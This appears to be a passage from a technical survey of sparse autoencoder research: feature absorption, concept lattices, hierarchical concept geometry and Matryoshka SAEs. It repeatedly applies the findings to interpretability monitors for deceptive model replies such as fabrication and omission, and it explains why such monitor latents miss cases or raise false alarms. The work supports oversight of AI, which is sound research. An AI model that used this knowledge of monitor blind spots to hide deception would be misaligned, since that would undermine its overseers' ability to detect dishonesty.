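Across 36 SAEs and 26 letters, the node matches its letter in only 5 percent of the 936 cases, where a match means that at least 70 percent of the node's tokens also belong to the letter. The match rate is 9 percent for Top-K SAEs and 2 percent for ReLU SAEs. In the most common case, 55 percent of the total, the node contains nearly all the tokens of its own letter and of no other letter, but it is 2.7 times as large as its letter. Picking the latent with the best F1 instead of the smallest one also gives a match rate of 5 percent.

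The extra tokens follow a pattern. The nodes hold between 25 and 90 percent of the tokens in which the letter comes second, but only 3 to 27 percent of those in which it comes neither first nor second. The node for B also includes "getBean" and "listBox", where B begins a new word inside the token. The latent seems to represent something like "B near the start", which is close to the human category but wider. These latents fit Priss's observation about neurons with a core group and some extras well.

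An ordinary labelling test would not have revealed this. A language model's rule for the node of B scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, which favours broad rules. For the same reason, a label for a "deception" latent could look better than it is if the test set contains far more deception than there will be in use.

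### Latents 3477 and 2108

One Top-K SAE with about 4,000 latents, 40 of them active per token, contains a good example of absorption. Its node for S is latent 3477, which roughly represents "S near the start" and has a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76. It misses 682 test tokens that begin with S. Under a version of the probe criterion, 486 of these are absorbed, and latent 2108 accounts for 306 of them. On tokens such as "stasis", "STOR" and "stal", latent 2108 fires strongly and latent 3477 does not fire.

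Latent 2108 responds to "st" anywhere in a token, so its concept is not a subcategory of "starts with S", although this looks like a textbook case of "starts with ST" absorbing its parent. The latent fires on 4,379 tokens, and only 56 percent of them start with S. The others contain "st" elsewhere, as in "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController".

Latent 2108's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.48 with the probe for S, four times that of the "short" latent described earlier. Since a latent adds the same direction every time it fires, latent 2108 also adds some of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction of "RestController", unless other latents cancel it. Adding latent 2108 to a monitor for S would recover 306 missed tokens but also cause many false alarms.

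### Overlap or nesting?

Zhang and colleagues generalise from this case. They found 7,067 absorbing latents across the 31 SAEs that had any. Of these, 99.99 percent were incomparable with the parent latent, and none lay inside its parent. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two model concepts rather than a child inside a parent.

The 99.99 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nesting account would also predict incomparability. A latent counts as absorbing because it fires where the parent does not, so it can hardly lie inside the parent. In the four-reply example, "fabrication" is a true child of "deception", yet the two latents became incomparable as soon as absorption removed one mark. The result isn't completely automatic, because the study counts one latent as inside another if 70 percent of its tokens are, and three absorbed test tokens are enough to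 make a latent absorbing. A latent with a few absorbed tokens and many shared ones could therefore have counted as inside the parent.

A better test is to restore the missing marks and check whether the absorbing latent would then lie inside the parent. "Fabrication" would, but latent 2108 probably would not. A parent that fired on every S token would fire on 56 percent of latent 2108's tokens, and to reach 70 percent it would also have to fire on about a third of latent 2108's other tokens.

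The argument therefore rests mainly on a different finding, that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens don't start with the letter. Many of these latents stand for a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", or "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". Such a latent represents a meaning, and only some of its tokens share a first letter. This is good evidence that the typical absorbing latent is not a child of the letter.

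The overall figure of "about half" doesn't rule out nesting in individual cases. Some latents may lie entirely within their letter, as the one for "short" and "SHORT" seems to. The criterion may also include latents with little connection to the letter. It accepts a cosine of 0.025 with the probe, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. The latent must also supply at least 40 percent of the activation's projection along the probe, which should exclude most chance matches, but some latents that fire very strongly could still pass.

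Overlap also makes absorption more expensive for the SAE, which the earlier two-feature model can show. Suppose that the parent feature is present in a share $r$ of the inputs on which the absorbing latent fires, always at strength 1, and that the parent latent is silent on all of them. The best the absorbing latent can do is to write a portion $r$ of the parent direction every time, and the average squared error is

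$$r(1-r)^2 + (1-r)\,r^2 = r(1-r) .$$

For a true child, $r$ is 1, so absorption adds no error in the simplest case. When half of the inputs are outside the category, the error is 0.25. An SAE should then learn absorption only if using the saved latent elsewhere reduces the error by more than this, which is most likely when very few latents can fire at once.

If deception is absorbed in the same way as spelling, the latent that absorbs it might not represent a type of deception. It could be a latent for audits that also fires on honest replies about audits. A search limited to latents with labels such as "fabrication" would miss it, and adding it to the monitor would raise false alarms.

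### Why the parent latent stays silent

A ReLU latent is inactive only when its encoder score is zero or negative, but a Top-K latent can also be inactive when its score is positive, if $K$ other latents score higher.

Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a narrower latent fired and the parent did not. In the Top-K SAEs, the parent usually did respond to the letter, but other latents scored higher and kept it out of the top $K$. With $K$ at 20, the parent's score was positive on 85 to 96 percent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent.

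The parent misses the top $K$ narrowly only when $K$ is 20. With $K$ at 80 or more, its median rank on the missed tokens was between 500 and 2,900, so allowing a few more active latents would not make it active there. A monitor could use the parent's score from before the ranking step, and how well that works would depend on how often the score is also positive on tokens that don't belong to the letter. In the ReLU SAEs, the parent's score on the missed tokens was by definition not positive, but the parent still ranked in the top 0.3 to 3 percent of all latents.

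The encoder directions of parent and child were almost at right angles. At first sight this contradicts the toy model, in which the parent's encoder reads $p - c$ and has a cosine of −0.71 with the child's. But that model has one child. If the parent's encoder subtracts $n$ children equally, its cosine with each of them is

$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n}} ,$$

which for 79 children is only −0.11. In the Top-K SAE with about 65,000 latents and 40 active, a letter has about 79 absorbing latents on average, so near-right angles are what the toy model would lead one to expect.

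The number of absorbing latents also makes absorption hard to repair by hand. Latent 2108 accounted for 45 percent of its parent's misses, but a typical absorbing latent accounts for about 1 percent. In the SAE with 79 absorbing latents per letter, it takes 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

### The same pair at three levels of sparsity

Absorption depends heavily on how many latents the SAE allows to fire. The table shows averages over the 26 letters for the widest Top-K SAEs, which have about 65,000 latents. A child is any other latent with at least half of its tokens belonging to the letter.

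| | 40 active | 160 active | 640 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the parent fires when a child does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a child fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Precision of the main parent latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the main parent latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Letters on which that latent fires for at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

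With 40 active latents, the parent often does not fire when a child fires, which is absorption. With 160, the parent fires on most of the tokens the child fires on, as the human categories would suggest. With 640, the parent fires on almost every token its children fire on, but it also fires on most tokens for about nine different letters, so it no longer detects a single letter. Zhang and colleagues regard these as three stages of one relation, not as separate defects.

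For a monitor, the middle column is the best of the three, but its F1 of 0.55 is still poor. Going from 40 to 160 active latents removes nearly all the absorption but halves the precision. So the trade-off between recall and precision that Chanin and colleagues found remains even when there is almost no absorption.

The second row of the table also gives a simpler way to measure absorption, which needs only labels and a record of which latents fire. Across the Top-K SAEs, this measure correlated at 0.975 with the probe criterion, and at 0.993 when the researchers also chose the parent latents without the probe. This would help with a category such as deception, for which nobody has a probe as reliable as the one for first letters.

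### Most misses are not absorption

Only 19 percent of the tokens that a letter's node misses are absorbed. For many of the rest, the model seems to represent the first letter weakly. Among nodes that hold tokens beginning with their letter plus some others, the dense probe correctly classified 97 percent of the letter's tokens inside the node but only 36 percent of those the node missed. Among Indonesian verbs that the parent missed and the probe classified correctly, 1 of the 84 beginning with "ber" and 6 of the 243 beginning with "me" were absorbed.

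The 19 percent figure probably understates the problem in the worst SAEs. A node has to fire on at least 70 percent of the cases for its letter, so the figure excludes latents that have lost most of their cases to absorption. In the two larger sizes of Top-K SAE, with 80 or fewer active latents, absorbing latents accounted for 50 to 71 percent of the cases the parent latents missed.

Low recall alone is therefore weak evidence of absorption. Across the 36 SAEs, the share of tokens that the parent latent missed had a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate. Counting only the misses on which another latent enriched for the letter fired raised the correlation to 0.95. The sparsest ReLU SAEs explain much of the difference. Their parent latents fired on as little as 9 percent of a letter's tokens, but no other latent took over the tokens they missed, so these SAEs had no latent for the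 letter.

### How much of a human hierarchy survives

Zhang and colleagues also mapped 1,628 human categories into each lattice, most of them letters and prefixes, plus 16 word lists such as weekdays and months. One category contains the other in 1,614 pairs, which gives 58,104 cases across all 36 SAEs. The smaller category had its own node inside the larger one's node in only 0.8 percent of these cases. The two shared a node in 39 percent, neither node contained the other in 29 percent, and the larger category had no node in 30 percent.

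The most informative pairs are those with incomparable nodes, where neither node is above the other in the lattice. The node for a letter represents "this letter near the start", so a prefix such as "tw" lies partly in the nodes of both T and W. It is placed in W's node because that node is smaller, even though every word that starts with "tw" starts with T. Only 1.4 percent of random subsets of a letter's words had a node incomparable with the letter's, compared with 27 percent of real prefixes, so the method alone does not produce this pattern.

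Word lists behaved similarly. Weekdays and months had latents of their own, but a list's node was incomparable with its group's node, such as "time", in 60 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for random subsets of a group. These word groups are the closest these experiments come to a category like deception. The result suggests that the latent for a type of deception could easily lie outside the "deception" latent, though four groups of common words are a small sample.

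Starting from the latents gives a more orderly picture. For each latent, the researchers found the smallest other latent that fired on at least 70 percent of its tokens. When this upper latent fired on under 1 percent of all tokens, the lower latent's concept was a kind of the upper latent's concept in 70 percent of 40 sampled pairs. For example, the latents for Reuters and CNN lay under a latent for news media. When the upper latent fired on over 10 percent of all tokens, the figure fell to 3 percent. Of the latents that had an upper latent, 87 percent had one this broad. Most inclusions between latents therefore occur because the upper latent fires so often, not because the lower concept is a kind of the upper one.

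Intersections can be more meaningful than the latents that form them. For example, one latent fires on forms of "add" and its translations, and another on verbs of arranging and sorting. The tokens on which both fire are verbs for adding, inserting or deleting, and a written rule described them with an F1 of 0.94. In a sample of 120 pairs that often fired together, a rule described 31 percent of the intersections with an F1 above 0.7. A monitor could use intersections to reduce false alarms, but they can't restore recall, because requiring another latent to fire never adds tokens to the intersection.

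### A geometric limit on broad latents

The closure grew in the four-reply example, and something similar happens in activation space. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so if it fires on two activations, it also fires on every activation between them. The same holds for any set of ReLU latents that must all fire. A category's convex hull is the region covered by all the points between its members. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a set of latents can pick out a category exactly only if no outside cases lie in this hull or come arbitrarily close to it. If the activation for an honest report lay between those for a fabrication and an omission, any such set that fired on both would also fire on the honest report.

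Top-K latents don't have this limit, because competition with other latents can remove parts of a latent's region. This can help or harm. In tests on images and restaurant reviews, 12 of 15 categories reached their best score with a single latent in a Top-K SAE, while 13 of 15 needed several latents in a ReLU SAE.

One of these tests is relevant to kinds of deception that are absent from an SAE's training data. The researchers left all pictures of tench, a kind of fish, out of training and then looked for latents that would detect them. The best combination in a ReLU SAE had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so latents learned from other categories identified most of the tench pictures but missed 39 percent. F1 was 0.74, compared with 0.87 when training included those pictures.

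### What the method cannot settle

Classical formal concept analysis is too strict for real latents. It includes a latent in a letter's description only if the latent fires on every token of that letter, and almost no latent does. Under this rule, in 96 percent of the nested pairs, the larger category had no node of its own and ended up at the top of the lattice with everything else.

If the rule is relaxed to 70 percent, the classical step of intersecting all the qualifying latents can produce a set that covers less than 70 percent of a letter's examples. For instance, five latents that each miss a different 10 percent of the examples have only half of them in common. In the experiment, the intersection fell below 70 percent in 84 percent of cases for Top-K SAEs and 99 percent for ReLU SAEs. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the smallest single latent instead, which reduces these failures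 to 3 or 4 percent.

With a 70 percent rule, the mathematical guarantees no longer apply. A small latent can count as inside a medium one, and the medium one as inside a large one, even though the small and large latents share no tokens. The relation is therefore not a true order, and the Galois connection does not ensure that a child's node falls below its parent's. The researchers chose the threshold by hand and only partly checked how much the results depend on it.

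Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simpler counts detect absorption at least as well as the lattice does. Every number in their study comes from counting overlaps between sets of tokens, and a latent's precision for the letter already ranks absorbing latents well. But the lattice gives every category a position, even one that no latent matches, which lets researchers distinguish a child that shares its parent's node from one with a node elsewhere.

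A concept's position in the lattice may not reflect its meaning. One synthetic test used overlapping clusters with no parent-child relationships. The lattice still had a hierarchy, because the regions learned for clusters near the centre tended to cover their outer neighbours. An apparent parent and child in an SAE could likewise result from where the latents' boundaries happen to fall.

Finally, the language experiments use single tokens, which can show spelling, word forms and simple word meanings but not whether a reply left something out. To build the same lattice for deception, researchers would need to use whole replies as objects and choose a rule for when a latent counts as firing on a reply. The loosest rule would give a latent a cross for a long reply even if it fired on only one token, while a stricter rule might require it to fire on most of them. The choice of rule could therefore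 decide whether "fabrication" appears inside "deception" or beside it.

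## Do language models store concepts as a hierarchy?

A latent can track a broad concept only if the model's activations contain something that all cases of the concept share. This was an assumption of the toy model of absorption, where every case of the child contained the parent's direction $p$ plus a direction $c$ at right angles to it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that real language models arrange concepts this way. Later work supports the shared direction but gives reasons to doubt that the right angles mean much.

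### A vector for the parent and a polytope for its children

The account covers the last step of a language model, where the final activation determines the next token. Each token $y$ has a vector $\gamma(y)$, called its unembedding, and the model scores the token by the dot product of the activation and this vector. Park and colleagues first "whiten" the unembeddings, which means centring them and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction:

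$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\bigl(\gamma(y) - \mathrm{E}[\gamma]\bigr).$$

In this space, a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ represents "animal" if adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to one another. It should not favour mammals over birds, for example. Park and colleagues prove that every animal word must then have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, and every other word a dot product of zero. They also prove that

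$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}).$$

The vector for a child concept is therefore the parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. The convex hull of the children's vectors is a polytope. For three children, such as mammal, bird and fish, it is a triangle at right angles to the parent's vector.

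An example with two children needs only three dimensions. Let $\ell_{\text{animal}} = (1,0,0)$, $\ell_{\text{mammal}} = (1,1,0)$ and $\ell_{\text{bird}} = (1,0,1)$. The table gives their dot products with three invented word vectors.

| Word | $g(y)$ | Animal | Mammal | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | $(1,1,-1)$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| eagle | $(1,-1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| chair | $(0,0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

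Adding the animal vector to the activation raises the scores of "dog" and "eagle" by 1 each, so the odds between them stay the same.

In the toy model's terms, $p$ is the animal vector and $c$ is $(0,1,0)$. A "mammal" latent that has absorbed "animal" writes $p + c$, which is the mammal vector in this account. Park and colleagues point out that the vectors for animal, mammal and bird overlap heavily and may be hard for an SAE to separate. They suggest looking for the parent and the differences instead. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an SAE design.

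### The tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the account on Gemma 2B, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words, looking for a direction along which those words lie close together and far from the rest of the vocabulary.

For most noun categories, the held-out words scored close to 1, which means full membership, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the vectors capture something general about a category, because a vector that fit only the words used to build it would not give new words high scores.

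They also calculated how adding the vector for a broad contrast, such as plant versus animal, to the activation changes the log odds between pairs of words. The table shows the average changes, with standard deviations.

| Broad contrast | Change on the broad contrast | Narrower contrast | Change on the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
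| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts barely move on average, as the account predicts. But a standard deviation of 1.22 means the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often change by a factor of three or more. The vectors were estimated partly from the words in this test, so the large effects on the broad contrasts are weaker evidence than the results on held-out words.

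### Right angles come cheaply

Across WordNet, the cosine between a parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was close to zero. When Park and colleagues used randomly chosen parents instead, the cosine was far from zero. That result was almost guaranteed, because if two vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, their difference has a cosine of −0.71 with the one subtracted.

Shuffled unembeddings were a harder control, and they produced right angles too. The reason is that the parent's word list contains the child's. Suppose the child has $N_a$ words, the parent has another $N_b$, and all the words have random vectors of squared length $d$. If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

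$$(v_{\text{child}} - v_{\text{parent}}) \cdot v_{\text{parent}} \approx \frac{N_b\, d}{(N_a + N_b)^2} - \frac{N_b\, d}{(N_a + N_b)^2} = 0 .$$

Any nested word lists would pass this test, whatever the words mean.

Park and colleagues therefore sampled 70 percent of each category's words separately, so the child's list was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine stayed near zero for the real unembeddings but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Averages of random vectors would give about −0.24 when the child has half of the parent's words, so the shuffled shift is expected by chance. The cosine for real words probably stays near zero because the words in a category share a component that hardly changes between samples. This control is therefore better evidence for the shared component than for the right angles.

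*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the objection by running the original code on new categories. The directions for joy and sadness were at right angles, although opposite emotions might be expected to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random words showed the same right angles and polytopes, and so did animal categories in a model with untrained unembeddings.

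The post explains this with an invented vocabulary of six tokens in six dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal. Call the first three tokens "bleggs" and the first of these a "lant". If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the vectors of the three bleggs, each of length 1, then

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \frac{a+b+c}{3}, \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} = a, \qquad \ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{3} = 0 .$$

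(The post uses the sum of the three vectors instead of the average, and with the sum this product is not zero.) A meaningless hierarchy therefore fits the theorem perfectly. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all orthogonal, but random directions in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Polytopes are even weaker evidence, because a few points in so many dimensions almost always form one.

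One of the original plots shows mammal words scoring high on both the "animal" and "mammal" vectors. A reader of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds that this result follows from the method, because those words had helped to define both vectors.

The post criticises an earlier workshop version of the work, and Park and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. The version they presented at a conference in 2025 includes the held-out words and the shuffled controls, which answer part of the criticism. A nonsense category can produce right angles, but its vector shouldn't pick out words that weren't used to compute it.

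The best evidence for a broad direction comes from sibling categories, such as mammal and bird. Their vectors resemble each other although their word lists barely overlap, and the resemblance disappears after shuffling. A latent for "animal" could track what such siblings share.

Two limits matter for monitors. The right angles disappear without whitening, while SAEs usually train on activations that nobody has whitened. Fortunately, the argument for absorption doesn't need them. If $p$ and $c$ have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$, one latent can write both at an L1 cost of

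$$\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\theta},$$

which is below 2 at every angle above zero. The second limit is that this way of whitening works only at the final layer, whereas monitors often read earlier ones. There is some evidence from inside the model: Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, cite two studies from the same year that recovered WordNet relations from hidden activations with linear maps.

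### Where the hierarchy may come from

Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry is real but give it a simpler origin. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They model the strength of this association for two words that are $d$ steps apart as

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d} .$$

This gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.01 for cousins, which are four steps apart. If the association is positive and falls with distance, the main axes of the resulting word vectors provably separate broad branches before narrow ones. In a small tree of organisms, one axis separates plants from animals, and later axes separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

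Nava and Wyart checked this on many 15-word trees from WordNet. The predicted axes matched those of word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, much better than they matched shuffled words. The predicted axes also matched Gemma 2B's unembeddings. The researchers then built vectors from the formula, without a language model, and applied the test from Park and colleagues. The differences between child and parent vectors were again nearly at right angles to the parent vectors.

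The geometry doesn't show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. A monitor doesn't need one, because a latent can track a shared direction whatever its origin. But the origin affects what the direction represents, and one that comes from words appearing together may represent a topic rather than a category.

### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

Xiong starts from attributes instead of categories. Each attribute $m$, such as "can fly", has a direction $\ell_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with vector $v$ has the attribute if

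$$v \cdot \ell_m \ge \tau_m .$$

Applying this rule to every object and attribute gives a formal context, which determines a concept lattice. Suppose eagles and bats pass the threshold for "can fly", and eagles and penguins pass the threshold for "lays eggs". The meet of these two concepts requires both attributes, so it contains only eagles. Their join requires only the attributes that all the fliers and egg-layers share. In this example they share none, so the join contains all three animals.

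Any table of crosses produces a lattice, even a table made with random directions, so the theorem behind the hypothesis isn't evidence about language models. The evidence has to come from how well the table and the order match human judgments.

Xiong took five domains from WordNet, with between 1,009 and 7,704 objects each, and had GPT-4o list the attributes and decide which objects have them. The object vectors came from the last layer of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The F1 scores were as follows:

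| Test | Animals, plants and food | Events and cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Does an object have an attribute? | 78.2 to 83.2 | 69.7 to 75.4 |
| Does one concept fall under another? | 57.1 to 77.1 | 61.1 to 69.6 |

Random directions scored between 45 and 50 on the first test, so the attributes seem to have usable directions. The evidence for an order between concepts is weaker. On plants, Mistral 7B scored 57.1, while a simpler method based on averages scored 60.5. Attribute scores were also lower in the abstract domains, which resemble deception more than animals do. Increasing model size from 3 to 70 billion parameters improved scores much more for events and cognition than for the physical domains.

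The results for meet and join are harder to interpret. Xiong gives each concept a profile of how strongly it has each attribute, then compares two concepts' values for each attribute, taking the smaller for the meet and the larger for the join. This looks reversed under the paper's definition. In simplified form, fliers have the profile $(1, 0)$ and egg-layers $(0, 1)$, so their meet should be $(1, 1)$, but the formula gives $(0, 0)$. The method ranked WordNet's meets and joins higher than two baselines did, but its top answers for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony" and "stallion", which are not zebras.

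### Lattices from masked language models

Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, recovered lattices from a model's answers instead of its vectors. They used BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in blanked-out words. When the language's name is blanked out of a sentence about a region's official language, BERT assigns a probability to each language. They repeated this for every region with three wordings of the sentence, combined the results, and put a cross for each region and language whose rescaled probability exceeded a threshold.

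BERT's base version ranked a correct answer first 75 percent of the time for regions and languages, but only about 8 percent of the time for animals and their behaviours. On the task of deciding which concepts an object belongs to, the best F1 scores were 0.71 for regions and 0.65 for animals. For diseases and symptoms, a version trained on biomedical text reached 0.61, while the ordinary versions failed. The concept lattice therefore depends on the model's training text.

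The lattice for regions included a concept few people would think to name, that of places where German and French are both official languages, such as Switzerland and Luxembourg. So a model's grouping can be sensible and still differ from a human list of categories. In image models, learned hierarchies rarely match explicit semantic ones, according to *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*. Xiong and Staab show that BERT's answers imply a lattice, but a model could give such answers without storing any broad concept for a latent to track.

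### What each answer would mean for deception

None of these studies tested deception, so applying their findings to it is inference. Park and colleagues' method defines a category by a list of words. For deception, the list would contain words such as "lie" and "fraud", and the resulting vector would represent mentions of deception, which a model can make honestly. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly notes that it is unclear how to define "truthfulness" or "sycophancy" with single words.

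If all types of deceptive reply share a direction, as mammals and birds seem to, then a broad latent for deception is possible, and absorption could explain why it misses omissions. But if that direction comes from which words occur together, the latent may also fire on honest discussions of fraud and miss calm, plausible lies, and improving its recall on omissions would not fix those errors.

On the attribute account, deception might be a combination of attributes, such as "this statement is misleading" and "the model has the correct information", represented by separate directions rather than a single one. A monitor would then need a different design that reads several latents and requires them to fire together. Absorption could affect each latent separately, and a gap in any one would lower the monitor's recall.

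The model may also divide deception in its own way, as BERT did with its German- and French-speaking regions. Dense probes for sixteen types of deception suggest this, since they fell into about four groups that didn't follow the usual names. If so, separate monitors for the model's own groups would probably catch more deception than any single "deception" latent.

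## Do nested dictionaries keep broad latents firing?

Even if all types of deception share a direction in a model, the training objective of an ordinary SAE rewards a broad latent for not firing wherever a narrower one can reconstruct that direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed an objective that penalises this. Their design, the Matryoshka SAE, is named after Russian nesting dolls. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which cover Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, all use a version of it.

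### The nested loss

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one, but its latents have a fixed order. Training picks several prefix sizes $m$, the largest being the whole dictionary, and asks the first $m$ latents to rebuild the activation without help from the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity terms}, \qquad \hat{a}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i .$$

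Here $M$ is the set of prefix sizes and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The encoder runs once per input, so a latent fires at the same strength in every prefix that contains it.

The same parent direction $p$ and child direction $c$ illustrate the effect on absorption, with two latents and prefixes of sizes 1 and 2. The parent latent comes first, and if it does not fire on $p + c$, the second latent outputs the merged direction.

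| On the input $p + c$ | Parent latent fires | Parent latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the first prefix | $\lVert c \rVert^2 = 1$ | $\lVert p + c \rVert^2 = 2$ |
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Total loss | $1 + 2\lambda$ | $2 + 1.41\lambda$ |

Silence still saves $0.59\lambda$, but it now costs 1, so it pays only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7. The toy experiment that first showed absorption used 0.00003. (*Feature Hedging* writes the loss with a separate sparsity penalty for each prefix, which lowers the threshold to about 0.6.)

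The protection depends on where the parent and child latents are in the order. A parent's failure to fire adds error only in prefixes that contain the parent but not the child. In the main SAE that Bussmann's team trained on Gemma 2 2B, the prefixes end at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, which divides the dictionary into five groups. If the parent is in the first group and the child is in the last, a silent parent worsens four of the five reconstructions. If both are in the same group, it worsens none, and the incentive to absorb is as strong as in an ordinary SAE. The last group holds 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary.

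This could matter for deception, which is a broad concept but may be rare in the training text. Latents in the early places remove a lot of reconstruction error, so they usually represent common concepts. A "deception" latent might end up in the same late group as the latents for fabrication and omission. Drawing new prefix sizes for every batch would put almost any two latents in different groups some of the time. Bussmann and colleagues tried this and found that it did about as well as fixed sizes on most tests and slightly worse on a few.

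### Results on toy data and language models

The first test used a tree of features in 20 dimensions, in which a child could occur only with its parent. An ordinary SAE with one latent per feature showed absorption. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents fired whichever child was present, and each decoder direction matched one true feature and contained little of any other.

A small model trained on children's stories gave a more natural example. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" but still had a general latent for female words.

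The main comparison was on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, using the *SAEBench* tests. At an L0 of 40 the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

A gap of 0.44 is too large to be noise, but the score also counts soft absorption, so it doesn't directly measure recall. The drop from three latents per letter to one is also useful, because reading a single latent now gives most of what the SAE represents about that letter.

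Sparse probing with a single latent is closer to what a monitor does. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 on 35 classification tasks covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. At low L0, they beat all six rival designs. This is the best sign that the benefit extends beyond spelling, although none of these tasks resembles deception.

If many child latents have absorbed their parents, their decoder directions should share components. Bussmann's team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it explained 55 percent of their variance when the first was a BatchTopK SAE and 42 percent when it was a Matryoshka SAE. The lower figure could reflect less absorption, but it could also reflect less merging of unrelated concepts such as "red" and "triangle".

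Nesting seems to make reconstruction only slightly worse. When the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model, it predicted the next token about as well as with other designs at higher L0, and somewhat worse at lower L0. Training with five prefixes took about 50 percent longer. Compared with five prefixes, three gave better predictions but more absorption, while ten gave slightly less absorption but clearly worse predictions and less interpretable latents.

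Nesting didn't help in every test. On models trained only to play chess and Othello, where the board state supplies the true features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the other SAEs tested, and slightly worse at high L0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, adds that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the trained SAE doesn't show that the model uses it.

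### Nesting by sparsity level

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies a model that links images with text, uses a different design with the same name. It nests by the number of active latents. Every reconstruction can draw on the whole dictionary, but the first uses only the strongest latent or two on each input, the next uses twice as many, and so on. The strongest few are meant to capture coarse concepts, and the rest to add detail.

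The two designs create opposite incentives for absorption. Suppose the SAE has to rebuild $p + c$ once with one active latent and once with two. Separate latents for $p$ and $c$ leave an error of 1 the first time and 0 the second, while a merged latent leaves no error either time. Nesting by sparsity level therefore favors the merged latent. The parent latent can stay silent without increasing the error, because every reconstruction can use the child's latent. This is a calculation for two features, not a measurement on a trained SAE. Still, good results for "Matryoshka" SAEs that nest by sparsity level are weak evidence that a broad latent will keep firing.

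### Feature hedging

Nesting by dictionary size creates its own problem, because the first prefix is in effect a very small SAE that has to account for thousands of features with few latents. A latent can lower the error by mixing in some of a related feature that has no latent in that prefix. *Feature Hedging* first described and named this problem.

The simplest case is a prefix with one latent. Let $p$ occur alone in 20 percent of inputs and together with $c$ in 5 percent. Suppose the latent reads and writes the same direction, $\cos\theta\, p + \sin\theta\, c$, and there is no offset. Its expected error is

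$$0.20 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta) .$$

A latent that represents only the parent has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.050. The error reaches its minimum of 0.038 where $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, at about 13 degrees. At that angle the latent contains 0.24 times as much of $c$ as of $p$. The SAE that *Feature Hedging* trained on these features learned a ratio of about a quarter in both its encoder and its decoder.

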